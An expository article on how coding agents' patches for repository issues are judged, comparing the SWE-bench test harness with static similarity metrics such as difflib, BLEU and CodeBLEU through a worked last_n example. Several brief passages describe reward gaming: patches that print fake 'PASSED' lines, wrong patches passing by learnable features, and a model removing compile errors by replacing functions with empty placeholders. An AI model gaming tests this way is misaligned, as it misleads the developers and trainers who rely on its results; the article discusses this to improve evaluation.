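# Running tests versus static code metrics for training and evaluating coding agents on repository issues

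## Issues, patches and the signals that judge them

A coding agent is a language model set up to work on software by itself, searching and editing files, running commands and reading the results. Researchers often ask these agents to fix a problem that a user has reported in an existing program. Each attempt ends in a proposed change to the code. Researchers can then judge whether the change is right by running the changed program against tests, or they can judge it without running it, by measuring how closely it resembles the developers' own fix or by asking another model. The choice of method affects the score that a laboratory reports for its agent and, if the laboratory also trains the agent on those verdicts, what the agent learns to do.

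### From issue to patch

A repository contains a software project's files and the history of every change to them. An issue is a message to the project's developers, usually a bug report or feature request. Someone who has a fix submits it as a pull request, which is a request to merge the change into the project's code. The change is called a patch, or diff. Git, a widely used program for tracking changes, prints a patch with a minus sign before each removed line, a plus sign before each added line, and a space before the unchanged lines around them.

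*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark that started research on this task, using issues and merged pull requests from 12 Python projects. The average issue is 195 words long, and the average codebase has 438,000 lines. The average gold patch, the change developers merged to fix the issue, adds or removes only about 33 lines, so a good part of the work is finding where to edit.

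A unit test is a short piece of code that calls part of the program with a chosen input and fails if the output differs from the expected one. Two kinds matter for an issue. A fail-to-pass test fails on the code before the gold patch and passes after it, so it checks the reported problem. A pass-to-pass test passes both before and after, so it checks behaviour that the fix should not change. *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes each task as an issue, a codebase and a set of tests. The agent can see the issue and the codebase. The tests are run afterwards and give a result of 1 or 0, and the resolve rate is the average of these results over all issues.

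A language model cannot open a file on its own, so it runs inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, returns their output to it and organises its steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that a score for "an agent" is always a score for the model and its scaffold working together. A rollout is one complete attempt by the agent at one issue. A model's output varies from run to run, so sixteen rollouts on one issue can produce sixteen different patches, some right and some wrong.

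### A small example

Take a Python function that should return the last n items of a list:

```python
def last_n(items, n):
    return items[-n:]
```

The expression `items[-n:]` starts n places from the end of the list and continues to the end. For the list [4, 7, 9] and n = 2, the function correctly returns [7, 9]. For n = 0 it should return an empty list, but it returns all three items, and a user files an issue. Two rules in the Python documentation's *An Informal Introduction to Python* explain the function's behavior. Minus zero is the same as zero, so `items[-0:]` starts at the beginning of the list. And when a slice reaches past the end of a list, Python returns the items that exist instead of raising an error, so asking for the last five of three items returns all three.

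The developers' fix, the gold patch, treats zero separately:

```diff
 def last_n(items, n):
-    return items[-n:]
+    return items[-n:] if n > 0 else []
```

Now suppose that an agent makes three rollouts and produces three other replacements for the faulty line:

- Patch A: `return items[max(len(items) - n, 0):]`
- Patch B: `return items[-n:] if n >= 0 else []`
- Patch C: `return items[len(items) - n:]`

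Patch A is correct. It counts forward from the start of the list instead of back from the end, and it returns the same result as the gold patch for every whole number n, though it shares little of the gold patch's wording. Patch B differs from the gold patch by a single character, an added equals sign, and that character sends n = 0 back down the faulty path. The bug is still there. Patch C does repair n = 0, but it breaks something that used to work. With three items and n = 5 it computes a starting point of −2 and returns the last two items, where the old code returned all three. (The damage is confined to values of n between the list's length and twice that length. At n = 6 the starting point is −3, and the whole list comes back as it should.)

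Patch A is not unusual. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 correct patches in which 45 differed from the developers' version, some because they changed a different part of the code.

### What a verdict is for

The most familiar use of a correctness signal is to report a benchmark score. The signal runs once, after the agent has finished, so its errors make the published score too high or too low but do not change the agent.

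A developer can also use a signal to choose among candidate patches by running the agent several times on the same issue, scoring every patch and submitting the one with the highest score. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 patches from the open model Qwen3-32B for each of 500 issues. Picking a patch at random resolved 22.6% of the issues, while picking with the benchmark's hidden tests resolved 51.4%. The aim is to recover as much of that gap as possible without the hidden tests, since nobody has written them yet when a real issue comes in. If a test helped to select a patch, passing it is no longer independent evidence that the patch is right, so Wu and colleagues ask evaluators to record which tests influenced the selection and which they held back.

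The remaining use of the signal is training. The milder method uses it as a filter, keeping only the rollouts it accepts and teaching the model to imitate them. The stronger method, reinforcement learning, uses it as a reward that pushes the model towards some rollouts and away from others. With either method, the agent learns from the signal's mistakes. A false verdict that recurs in training teaches the agent a habit, whereas on a benchmark it would spoil only one data point.

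### Tests, static metrics and learned scorers

Signals for judging a patch are either execution-based or execution-free. An execution-based signal comes from running the patched code, nearly always through tests. Execution-free signals come from static metrics or learned scorers. A static metric applies a fixed rule to the text or structure of the code. The main example is patch similarity, which measures how closely a patch matches the gold patch. A learned scorer is a model that reads the patch, and often the record of the agent's work, and estimates whether the patch is correct.

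*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, classifies rewards slightly differently. It separates rewards that come from tools, rewards that compare output with a reference, and learned evaluators. Tests belong to the tool group, but so do compilers and code analysers, some of which never run the program. A type checker is therefore in the same group as tests, but it would be a static metric if signals were divided by whether the patched code ran. Dividing them that way is better for comparing how much work each signal takes, because running the code requires first building a working copy of the project with all its dependencies.

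The three signals also have different requirements. Running tests needs that working copy and tests that someone has already written. Patch similarity needs a gold patch, which exists only for old issues with a merged fix. Once trained, a learned scorer can score a patch without running tests or using a gold patch, but its scores depend on the underlying model and may shift when that model changes. Masud and colleagues conclude that issue resolution should use execution as the main reward wherever a repository's tests are available, with the other signals in support. This is the conventional view, but the evidence for it is mixed.

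### Two ways of being wrong

A false accept is a wrong patch that the signal approves; approving Patch B would be one. A false reject is a correct patch that the signal turns down, as would happen if a signal refused Patch A for looking unfamiliar. Two ratios summarise how a signal does on a batch of patches:

- precision = correct patches accepted / all patches accepted
- recall = correct patches accepted / all correct patches

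False accepts lower precision and false rejects lower recall. A signal can have high precision but low recall, or the reverse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automatic checkers, reports that rule-based checkers of mathematical answers have an average recall between 0.86 and 0.93 and a precision of at least 0.99, so nearly all the answers they accept are correct. On general science questions, the recall of such checkers falls to between 0.35 and 0.58, so they reject about half of the correct answers.

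Precision depends on the agent as well as on the signal. Suppose a signal accepts 90% of correct patches and 10% of wrong ones. If an agent produces 100 patches and 20 are correct, the signal accepts 18 correct and 8 wrong, a precision of 69%. If a stronger agent produces 100 patches and 60 are correct, the same signal accepts 54 correct and 4 wrong, a precision of 93%. For this reason, some researchers report the two error rates separately. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark of 619 tasks for judging test suites, measures the share of correct patches that a suite accepts, which is recall, and the share of wrong patches that it rejects.

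The two error rates also give a rough estimate of how well a pass/fail reward separates correct patches from wrong ones in training. A correct patch earns a reward of 1 unless the signal falsely rejects it, and a wrong patch earns 0 unless the signal falsely accepts it. The average difference in reward between a correct and a wrong patch is therefore 1 minus the false-accept rate minus the false-reject rate. With rates of 10% each, the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.8. Gupta and Joshi stress that this calculation assumes random errors. If wrong patches pass because of a feature the agent can learn to produce, the false-accept rate will rise during training, and the initial rate will be a poor guide to the final one.

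All of these numbers depend on knowing which patches are correct, but usually researchers know only which ones passed the tests. Wu and colleagues call a patch "plausible" if it passes a given set of tests and "correct" if it does what the software is supposed to do. The two are easily confused. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer on rollouts labelled by running fail-to-pass tests, which is a sensible way to get labels in bulk. But when such a scorer disagrees with the tests, the disagreement counts as the scorer's error, even when the tests are wrong.

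### Sparse and graded rewards

A pass/fail verdict is a sparse signal because it comes only once, at the end of a rollout that may contain dozens of steps, and has only two values. A patch that fixes nine-tenths of the problem gets the same 0 as an empty one. A graded signal can also take values in between. Patch similarity and most learned scorers are graded. Tests can be graded too if the trainer rewards the fail-to-pass rate, which is the share of an issue's fail-to-pass tests that the patch makes pass.

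The difference matters because of how the most common training method uses rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem. The agent makes a group of rollouts on one issue, the signal gives each a reward, and the trainer computes for each rollout

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

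A positive advantage makes everything the model wrote in that rollout more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If two out of eight rollouts pass the tests, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the issue. Such groups are common, and some versions of the method drop them. A graded signal nearly always avoids these ties, which is its main appeal for hard issues.

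But dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences in score. If four rollouts score 0.50 and four score 0.52, the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if four had failed and four had passed. A difference of 0.02 that reflects only coding style then changes the model as much as the difference between a broken program and a working one. Some researchers leave the division out, but according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this gives less weight to problems that the model almost always fails, where it could learn the most from a rare success.

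A signal can therefore be good for choosing patches but bad for training agents, because choosing uses only the top score in each group, while GRPO uses all of them. Shum and colleagues found this with two learned scorers that raised the resolve rate by almost the same amount when used to pick the best of several patches. As a training reward, one produced steady improvement, while the other made training unstable and the run eventually collapsed.

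## How running tests decides whether an issue is resolved

Most benchmarks for issue resolution still use the procedure that Jimenez and colleagues devised for SWE-bench in 2023. It relies on developers often adding a test for a bug in the same pull request that fixes it. Such a pull request contains both a fix and a way to check other fixes. Turning it into a benchmark task requires separating the fix from the test and getting the test to run years later.

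### Labelling the tests

Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests from the 12 projects. They kept the 11,407 that the developers had merged, that were tied to an issue in their text or commit messages (with a phrase such as "fixes #24"), and that changed a file with a word like "test" in its path. A script then split each diff by file into two patches that the agent doesn't see. The test patch contains the changes to test files, and the gold patch contains all other changes.

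To run the tests, the team needed a working installation of each project as it stood at the time, with the right version of Python and of the libraries it depends on. They built these environments by hand, one for each release of each project, from the project's own installation instructions. A separate environment for every pull request would have installed more reliably, but it would have taken far more manual work. With the environment in place, they ran the tests twice:

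1. Reset the project to its state just before the pull request and install it.
2. Apply the test patch, run the test files that it changes, and save the log.
3. Apply the gold patch, run the same test files again, and save the second log.

Each test now has two results, which together show whether it is fail-to-pass, pass-to-pass or neither. Tests in neither group are not used to decide whether the issue is resolved, because they fail even with the developers' own fix.

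The team discarded every issue that had no fail-to-pass test or whose first log contained an import or attribute error. Such an error suggests that the tests call a function that the gold patch introduced and whose name nobody could guess from the issue. The remaining 2,294 issues have a median of one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

### Judging a candidate patch

To judge an agent's patch, the harness (the program that applies patches and runs tests) repeats the last run with the agent's patch in place of the gold patch. If the patch does not fit the code, the harness tries to repair its formatting, for example by recalculating line numbers. If that fails, the patch scores 0. Jimenez and colleagues moved the harness to Docker in June 2024, so each patch now runs in a container, an isolated copy of the project with its dependencies already installed. According to SWE-bench's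 *Evaluation Harness Reference*, a container starts from three layers: the language and its tools, then the project's dependencies, then the settings for the particular issue.

The run produces a plain-text log. Projects print their results in different formats, so a parser written for the project extracts each test's name and status, and the harness compares them with the stored labels. SWE-bench's *Harness API* documents how the current code handles unusual cases. A test missing from the log normally counts as failed. So does a skipped fail-to-pass test, because otherwise a patch that made all of those tests skip would count as a complete fix. A skipped pass-to-pass test does not count against the patch.

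A patch can also contain code that prints its own "PASSED" lines. The harness therefore checks the log against the exit code, a number that the test command returns when it finishes and that is zero if the command succeeded. If the exit code indicates a failure but the log lists no failed tests, the harness discards the run. For six JavaScript projects, the harness counts a missing test as passed. It also looks for evidence that these projects' tests started, because otherwise every test would count as passed if the browser failed to launch.

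The `last_n` function from the previous section can go through the same procedure. Suppose the developers' pull request added two tests:

```python
def test_zero():
    assert last_n([1, 2, 3], 0) == []

def test_two():
    assert last_n([1, 2, 3], 2) == [2, 3]
```

`test_zero` fails on the original code and `test_two` passes. Both pass with the gold patch, so `test_zero` is fail-to-pass and `test_two` is pass-to-pass. A third test could request the last five items of the same list and check that the whole list is returned. The original code and the gold patch would both pass it, so it would also be pass-to-pass.

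| Patch | n = 0 | n = 2 | Verdict with two tests | n = 5 | Verdict with three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | passes | passes | resolved | passes | resolved |
| B | fails | passes | not resolved | passes | not resolved |
| C | passes | passes | resolved | fails | not resolved |

Patch A passes the tests and Patch B fails them, regardless of how closely each resembles the gold patch. With only the first two tests, Patch C is a false accept. The third test catches it because it uses one of the only two values, n = 4 and n = 5, at which Patch C fails on this list. A developer who wanted a number larger than the list's length and chose 10 would have missed the bug.

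### All or nothing, or partial credit

For one issue, let F be the number of fail-to-pass tests and f the number of them that pass with the agent's patch. Let P and p be the same counts for the pass-to-pass tests. Then

- resolved = 1 if f = F and p = P, and 0 otherwise
- fail-to-pass rate = f / F

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the first rule as the standard criterion for a pass/fail reward. The second rule gives partial credit but leaves out the pass-to-pass tests, so a patch can score 100% while breaking something else, as Patch C does with the three tests above. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with a measure called Fix Rate, which equals the fail-to-pass rate if every pass-to-pass test still passes, and 0 otherwise.

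A patch that passes nine tests out of ten is never resolved. Its partial credit depends on which test fails:

| The ten tests | The test that fails | Fail-to-pass rate | Fix Rate | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 fail-to-pass | fail-to-pass | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 5 fail-to-pass, 5 pass-to-pass | fail-to-pass | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 5 fail-to-pass, 5 pass-to-pass | pass-to-pass | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

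Partial credit is useful only if agents earn it, and they seldom do on ordinary issues. About 60% of the issues in SWE-bench have a single fail-to-pass test, so the pass rate can only be 0 or 1. Jimenez and colleagues sorted 1,078 patches from Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, by test result and found that only 35 passed some but not all of the fail-to-pass tests. Larger tasks leave more room for partial credit. Le and colleagues ask agents to make all the changes between two releases of a project, and these tasks average 81 fail-to-pass tests.

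*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) reports both measures for the same runs. The experiment compared two versions of a scaffold around one small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, running with a limited context window. The improved version shortened old command output and intervened when the model repeated itself. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench issues that engineers confirmed as solvable, SWE-bench Pro is a later benchmark, and FeatureBench tests building new features.

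| Benchmark | Tasks used | Mean fail-to-pass rate, basic → improved | Resolve rate, basic → improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 169 | 28% → 49% | 25% → 43% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 316 | 15% → 33% | 10% → 23% |
| FeatureBench | 183 | 11% → 20% | 1% → 2% |

On Verified, the resolve rate and the fail-to-pass rate are close and rise together, so partial credit adds little. On FeatureBench, the improved scaffold nearly doubled the fail-to-pass rate but raised the number of finished tasks only from two to three, so the resolve rate alone would show almost no effect. The fail-to-pass rate doesn't measure whether a partly working feature is useful to a user.

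Published fail-to-pass rates are not always comparable, because researchers calculate them in different ways. Lewis computes a rate for each task and averages them, so every task has equal weight. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) gives a formula that divides the number of fail-to-pass tests passed across all tasks by the total number of such tests. An agent that passes all 99 fail-to-pass tests for one task and fails the only one for another would score 50% by the first method and 99% by the second.

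The share of pass-to-pass tests that still pass is a poor measure of progress by itself, because an empty patch scores 100%. *WideSWE* (2026), a benchmark of changes that span several repositories, also pools its tests. An agent built on Google's Gemini passed 9% of its fail-to-pass tests but 97% of its pass-to-pass tests.

### When the developers wrote no tests

The SWE-bench method turned 93,000 pull requests into 2,294 issues, which is enough for a benchmark but not much for training. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that someone had filed an issue and written tests. It starts from commits, the saved changes in a project's history, and keeps those that edit at most 100 lines outside the test files. To build an environment for an old commit, it generates several combinations of library versions and tries each until one works.

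If the commit came with tests, Jain and colleagues run them before and after the change and look for fail-to-pass tests, as in SWE-bench. If it did not, a language model writes the tests, given the gold patch. A model then writes the missing issue from the commit, the tests and the error messages, following instructions to describe the bug without revealing the solution. This process produced 8,135 tasks.

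Tests written by a model that has seen the gold patch could check details found only in that patch, and so reject other correct patches. Writing the issue after the tests should reduce this risk, because the issue then describes what the tests check. In one relevant comparison, Jain and colleagues trained one model to imitate 400 successful rollouts on real issues and another to imitate 400 on artificial ones. The two resolved 28.0% and 27.8% of SWE-bench Verified, so the artificial tasks were about as good for teaching by imitation. The experiment did not use the tests as a reward in reinforcement learning, where an agent has much more opportunity to exploit their weaknesses.

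Setting up the environment is the most tedious part of the process, and *daVinci-Env* (2026) uses agents for this too. Some write the installation file and the script that runs the tests. Another reads the output, decides whether the installation or the script caused a failure, and sends instructions to the agent responsible. The work on an issue succeeds when the tests go from failing to passing.

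A new issue has no gold patch, so the model has to write a test from the description alone. Researchers call this a reproduction test because it should fail for the reason the user reported. *SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) measures how well models write these tests for old issues, where the gold patch is available to check them. A set of tests succeeds if at least one fails before the gold patch is applied and passes afterward, and none fails on the fixed code.

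The best agent in the study, which ran on GPT-4, wrote at least one test that failed on the original code for 46.4% of issues, but it wrote one that then passed with the gold patch for only 19.2%. In the other cases, the tests failed for a different reason, such as a mistake in the test. Models have improved since 2024, but it is still difficult to tell a good test from a faulty one before a fix exists, because both fail. Jain and colleagues trained a model specifically to write tests for choosing among candidate patches, and many of its tests passed on the buggy code or failed on the correct patch.

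(In this line of research "fail-to-pass rate" has another meaning. *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026) uses it for the percentage of generated tests that fail before the fix and pass after it, which is a score for the tests and not for a patch.)

A test that fails before a fix and passes after it may still be too strict. *SWEPatchTest* warns that generated tests may check behaviour that the official tests do not. If such a test rejects a patch that the official tests accept, someone has to reread the issue to determine whether the patch is wrong or the test checks something the issue doesn't require.

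### What breaks when the tests run

A simple way to check a harness is to run it on the gold patches, which should pass every time. Mündler and colleagues did this for all 2,294 SWE-bench issues and excluded 311 (14%) because the gold patch did not pass reliably or the run ended in an error. In some Django tests, a web request occasionally returned a server error unrelated to the patch. A setup problem stopped tests in the documentation tool Sphinx, while slow tests in the algebra library SymPy timed out.

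Researchers who write their own harness can do much worse. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), 23 of 50 gold patches failed at first. Nine failed because the harness used the standard Python test program for Django and SymPy, which have their own. Three failed because the output contained colour codes that the parser could not handle. Seven more failed because test names in the log no longer matched those on SWE-bench's list, so the harness could not find the tests. *MemGym* (2026) describes five similar bugs in the harness for SWE-Gym, a set of training issues, including two parsers that could not read a project's output and a time limit too short for downloading the containers. Fixing them raised the number of issues counted as resolved by Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 129 to 166 out of 500, although neither the model nor its patches had improved.

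Flaky tests, which both pass and fail on the same version of the code, are harder to get rid of. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) argues that a test's code often lacks the information needed to recognise it as flaky. Repeated runs can also miss flaky tests. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) reran 137 tests that an earlier study had found to be flaky, using different hardware. Only 62 gave differing results, while another 61 passed every time in up to 100 runs. A laboratory that checks its tests carefully on one set of machines can therefore still encounter flaky ones on another.

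A single flaky test can cause training to penalize a correct patch. Suppose an agent makes eight rollouts on an issue and all eight patches are correct, but one pass-to-pass test fails at random in 5% of runs. The chance that at least one rollout fails is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. If exactly one fails, GRPO gives it an advantage of −2.65 and gives the other seven +0.38 each. The model then learns to avoid what it did in the failed rollout, even though the patch was correct. Without the flaky test, all eight advantages would have been zero.

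When a run times out, the harness discards all its results, including those of tests that had already passed. The cause may be an endless loop in the patch or a slow machine. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* has one count for failures that either the environment or the patch could have caused, and another for issues that produced no result. A laboratory's score depends on whether it includes the ungraded issues. If an agent resolves 250 of 500 issues and 25 end without a result, its resolve rate is 50% of all issues but 52.6% of those graded. The guide also warns that the harness stores verdicts under the name of the run. Anyone who submits a new patch for the same issue under the old name gets the old patch's verdict.

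Environments also change over time, because installing a project means downloading other people's libraries. The research group Epoch AI notes that SWE-bench's build instructions mostly do not fix the version of each library. Two laboratories that build the same container a year apart may therefore test the same patch against different libraries, and the build fails if an old version is no longer available online. Epoch AI published 2,290 ready-made containers so that others could skip the build.

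All of these faults can make the harness reject correct patches, but its choice of test files can make it accept incorrect ones. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their pull request, and a project may have hundreds of others. Suppose the `last_n` project already had a test for n = 5 in a file for another feature that uses the function. The developers had no reason to change that file when they fixed n = 0, so the harness would not run it, and Patch C would count as resolved.

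## How static metrics score a patch, and how well the scores track working code

A static metric doesn't run any code, so it avoids the faults of a test run. It needs no container, log parser or time limit, and it gives the same two texts the same score on any machine. Most static metrics measure how similar the agent's patch is to the gold patch. Similarity is good evidence of correctness if a bug has only one natural fix and near copies of that fix also work, but neither is true of the `last_n` bug.

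### Comparing the text

The strictest metric is exact match, which is 1 if the patch is identical to the developers' fix and 0 otherwise. It almost never accepts a wrong patch, since a copy of a working fix also works, but it rejects every correct patch that is written differently. Patches A, B and C all score 0. *Adapting Knowledge Prompt Tuning for Enhanced Automated Program Repair* (Cai and Jiang, 2025) also counts a patch as correct if it has the same grammatical structure as the developers' fix, so differences in layout don't matter. This usually raised the models' scores by about one percentage point or less.

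Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. Each edit changes one character or one token, such as a name, a number, an operator or a bracket. Dividing the distance by the length of the longer text gives a value between 0 and 1. Patch A is ten tokens away from the gold line. Patch B is one token away, because it has `>=` where the gold line has `>`.

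Python's standard library has a module for comparing sequences, difflib. Its `SequenceMatcher` works as follows:

1. Find the longest block of characters that both texts contain.
2. Repeat the search in the text to the left of that block and in the text to its right, and continue until the remaining pieces have nothing in common.
3. Add up the lengths of the blocks to get M, and let T be the total length of the two texts.

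The score is then

- ratio = 2M / T

Identical texts score 1, and texts with no characters in common score 0. The gold line has 34 characters and Patch C's line has 29, so T is 63. Their longest common block is `return items[`, with 13 characters. The longest common block to its right is `n:]`, with 3, and a minus sign just before that adds 1. M is therefore 17, and the ratio is 2 × 17 / 63, or 0.54.

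Patch B's line contains all 34 characters of the gold line plus one more, so it scores 68/69, or 0.99. Patch A shares 17 characters with the gold line, as Patch C does, but scores only 34/71, or 0.48, because its line is eight characters longer. The scores rank the patches in reverse order of correctness, with Patch B first although it doesn't fix the bug, Patch C second although it fixes the bug but breaks something else, and the correct Patch A last. The order of the two texts can also change the score. With the gold line second, `SequenceMatcher` splits Patch A's line in different places, finds 20 common characters and returns 0.56, just above Patch C.

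BLEU, a metric from 2002 for machine translation, compares short runs of tokens called n-grams, where n is the number of tokens in the run. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference text. A repeated n-gram counts only as often as the reference contains it. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (2024) gives the general formula, which with equal weights becomes

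- BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is the brevity penalty. It is 1 if the candidate is longer than the reference, and e^(1 − reference length / candidate length) otherwise. Without it, a candidate consisting of one correct fragment would get full marks. For Patch B the four precisions are 13/14, 11/13, 9/12 and 7/11, and BLEU is 0.78. Patch A has no run of four tokens in common with the gold line, so p₄ is 0 and the whole score is 0. (Some versions of BLEU add a small constant to prevent this.)

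The table adds a line for an agent that changes nothing.

| Replacement line | Behaviour | difflib ratio | Token edits from gold line | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch B | bug remains | 0.99 | 1 | 0.78 |
| No change | bug remains | 0.67 | 7 | 0.37 |
| Patch C | fixes n = 0, breaks some larger n | 0.54 | 9 | 0.26 |
| Patch A | correct | 0.48 | 10 | 0.00 |

The three metrics agree on the order, and all of them put the original faulty line above the correct patch.

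Published systems compare whole diffs rather than single lines. SWE-RL, for example, a training method that uses the difflib ratio as its reward, compares the agent's patch with the gold patch. For the three-line diffs of the `last_n` fix, the ratios are 0.99 for Patch B, 0.82 for Patch C and 0.79 for Patch A. The order is the same as for single lines, but the gaps are smaller because all the diffs share the same function header and removed line. An agent that changes nothing produces an empty diff and scores 0.

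### Comparing the structure

A parser turns code into a syntax tree. For `last_n`, the return statement is at the top, the expression it returns is below it, and the names and numbers are at the bottom. Syntax-tree match is the share of the candidate's subtrees that also occur in the reference's tree. It ignores spacing and comments, and some versions ignore variable names too.

CodeBLEU, introduced in 2020, combines this with BLEU. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PATCHBENCH*, a study of agents that repair security flaws, write it as a weighted sum:

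- CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × weighted BLEU + γ × syntax-tree match + δ × data-flow match

Weighted BLEU gives more weight to the language's keywords, such as `if` and `return`, than to other tokens. Data-flow match records which values each variable depends on and measures how many of the candidate's dependencies also occur in the reference. Each component of the combined score usually has a weight of one quarter.

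The two structural parts can detect a missing condition or a wrong variable, even when the formatting differs. They help little with Patch B, whose line has the same shape and variables as the gold line. A tree comparison that records only the presence of a comparison, and not its operator, treats `>` and `>=` as equal. Patch A returns the same lists as the gold line, but its structure differs as much as its wording because it has no condition and calls two functions that the gold line does not. Recognizing that the two lines are equivalent requires working out what they compute.

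### Checks that need no gold patch

Other static checks look only at the patched code, so they also work on a new issue. A parser rejects code that breaks the language's grammar. A type checker finds values of the wrong kind, such as text where a function expects a number. A linter searches for suspicious patterns, such as an unused variable. A complexity count adds up branches and levels of nesting.

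All four versions of `last_n` are valid Python and return a list, so a parser and a type checker accept them all, including the original bug. The branch count is one for the gold line and Patch B, and zero for Patches A and C. These checks can show that a patch is broken in certain ways, but passing them is weak evidence that it fixes the issue.

Compiling is the most common check of this kind in languages such as C. In *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair*, Nepal, Aryal and colleagues (2026) tested how well it measures repair, using 203 C and C++ functions with known security flaws. They had three small open models write 3,045 patches each, then tried to compile every patched function outside its project, with placeholders for missing definitions. About 64% of the compilation failures came from missing project code, faults in the dataset or the compilation setup. When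 they switched the compiler to an older version of the C standard, 1.8 to 2.7 times as many of the same patches compiled.

A coding agent works in the full repository, so missing project code is less of a problem. Nepal and colleagues also ran an experiment more relevant to agents, in which they returned the compiler's error messages to a model and let it try again, for three rounds in total. The share of patches that compiled rose from 3.9% to 9.4%, but some of the new successes had removed the errors by replacing the function with an empty declaration or a placeholder.

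Security analysers, which search code for dangerous patterns, have a similar weakness. Nepal and colleagues ran the analyser Semgrep on 9,131 patches and got no warnings, partly because Semgrep reports no flaws in code it cannot parse. Results also vary between analysers. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of code-quality research, cites a comparison in which Bandit flagged between 28% and 46% of the generated programs and CodeQL flagged between 9.1% and 17% of the same programs.

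Longer programs also get more warnings, so *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) divides warning counts by the number of lines. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) runs analysers only on patches that have already passed the SWE-bench tests. This order makes sense because patches that delete the feature have usually failed the tests by then, and warnings can help to choose between the working patches that remain.

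### Credit for code that nobody changed

Many studies of program repair compute CodeBLEU on the whole patched function. A fix usually changes a small part of a function, so most of the score comes from unchanged code. Including the function header raises the difflib ratio to the gold version from 0.48 to 0.70 for the correct Patch A and from 0.67 to 0.83 for the original buggy function.

The same thing happens on real bugs. Cai and Jiang tested a baseline that returns the buggy code unchanged, using six repair datasets in four programming languages. Its CodeBLEU ranged from 57 to 91 out of 100. On the Python dataset BugsInPy, the baseline scored 76.9 and one of their trained models scored 74.4, so choosing between them by CodeBLEU would have favored the baseline, even though the model reproduced the developers' fix exactly for 13% of the bugs. Nepal and colleagues got the same result in C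 and C++, where an unchanged copy scored 0.775 and their three models averaged between 0.46 and 0.68.

*Excision Score* (Gruzinov, Sycheva and colleagues, 2025) shows why a metric that compares only two texts inevitably rewards unchanged code. If the edit stays the same size while the surrounding text grows, BLEU approaches 1 whether or not the edit is correct. In a repository with hundreds of thousands of lines, even a wrong edit would score very close to 1. The remedy is to use the original code as a third text and score only what changed.

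Nepal and colleagues do this with a metric called diff_F1. It takes the lines that each patch adds and the lines that each patch removes, ignores the order of the tokens, and computes for each of the two groups

- F1 = 2 × tokens in common / (tokens in the gold patch's lines + tokens in the candidate's lines)

The final score is the average of the scores for added and removed lines. An unchanged copy now scores 0, and the three models average between 0.21 and 0.28. But a function body that only returns zero averages 0.22, about the same as a real attempt, because it removes many of the same lines the developers removed. On the `last_n` example, diff_F1 gives Patch B 0.98, Patch C 0.78 and Patch A 0.77, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

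### Similarity and test results

Doubts about these metrics are older than coding agents. OpenAI's *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reported that wrong programs often had higher BLEU scores than programs equivalent to the reference. *VerilogEval* (2023) found that the BLEU scores of right and wrong programs also overlap in Verilog, a circuit design language. In *A Controlled Experiment of Different Code Representations for Learning-Based Bug Repair* (2021), BLEU rose between two settings while repair accuracy fell. According to Nepal and colleagues, *Out of the BLEU* (2022) found that BLEU-style metrics agree only weakly with human judgements of code and can rank systems differently from people. *Neural Machine Translation for Code Generation* (2023) describes an even earlier study that found BLEU unsuitable for code translated between programming languages and proposed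 comparing text, syntax trees and dependency graphs instead.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. They explain why researchers moved from BLEU to tests, but they come from much weaker models that mostly wrote or translated short pieces of code.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with AI in OSS-Fuzz*, tested how well the scores track working code on patches from an agent. OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that feeds semi-random inputs to open-source programs until one crashes, so each bug comes with an input that triggers it. The team selected 124 bugs that developers had fixed with one continuous change inside a single function, and told the agent which function to edit. The agent produced 111 patches that compiled, of which 86 stopped the crash and 25 did not.

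CodeBLEU averaged 0.873 for the patches that stopped the crash and 0.878 for those that did not. The point-biserial correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between a score and a yes-or-no result, was −0.008 (p = 0.94). If CodeBLEU and success were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur 94% of the time.

The study is small, and its design leaves several ways for a real relationship to stay hidden:

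- With 111 patches, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.19 to 0.18. This rules out a strong relationship but not a weak one.
- Zhang and colleagues compared whole functions, so unchanged code pushed nearly all the scores towards the top of the scale.
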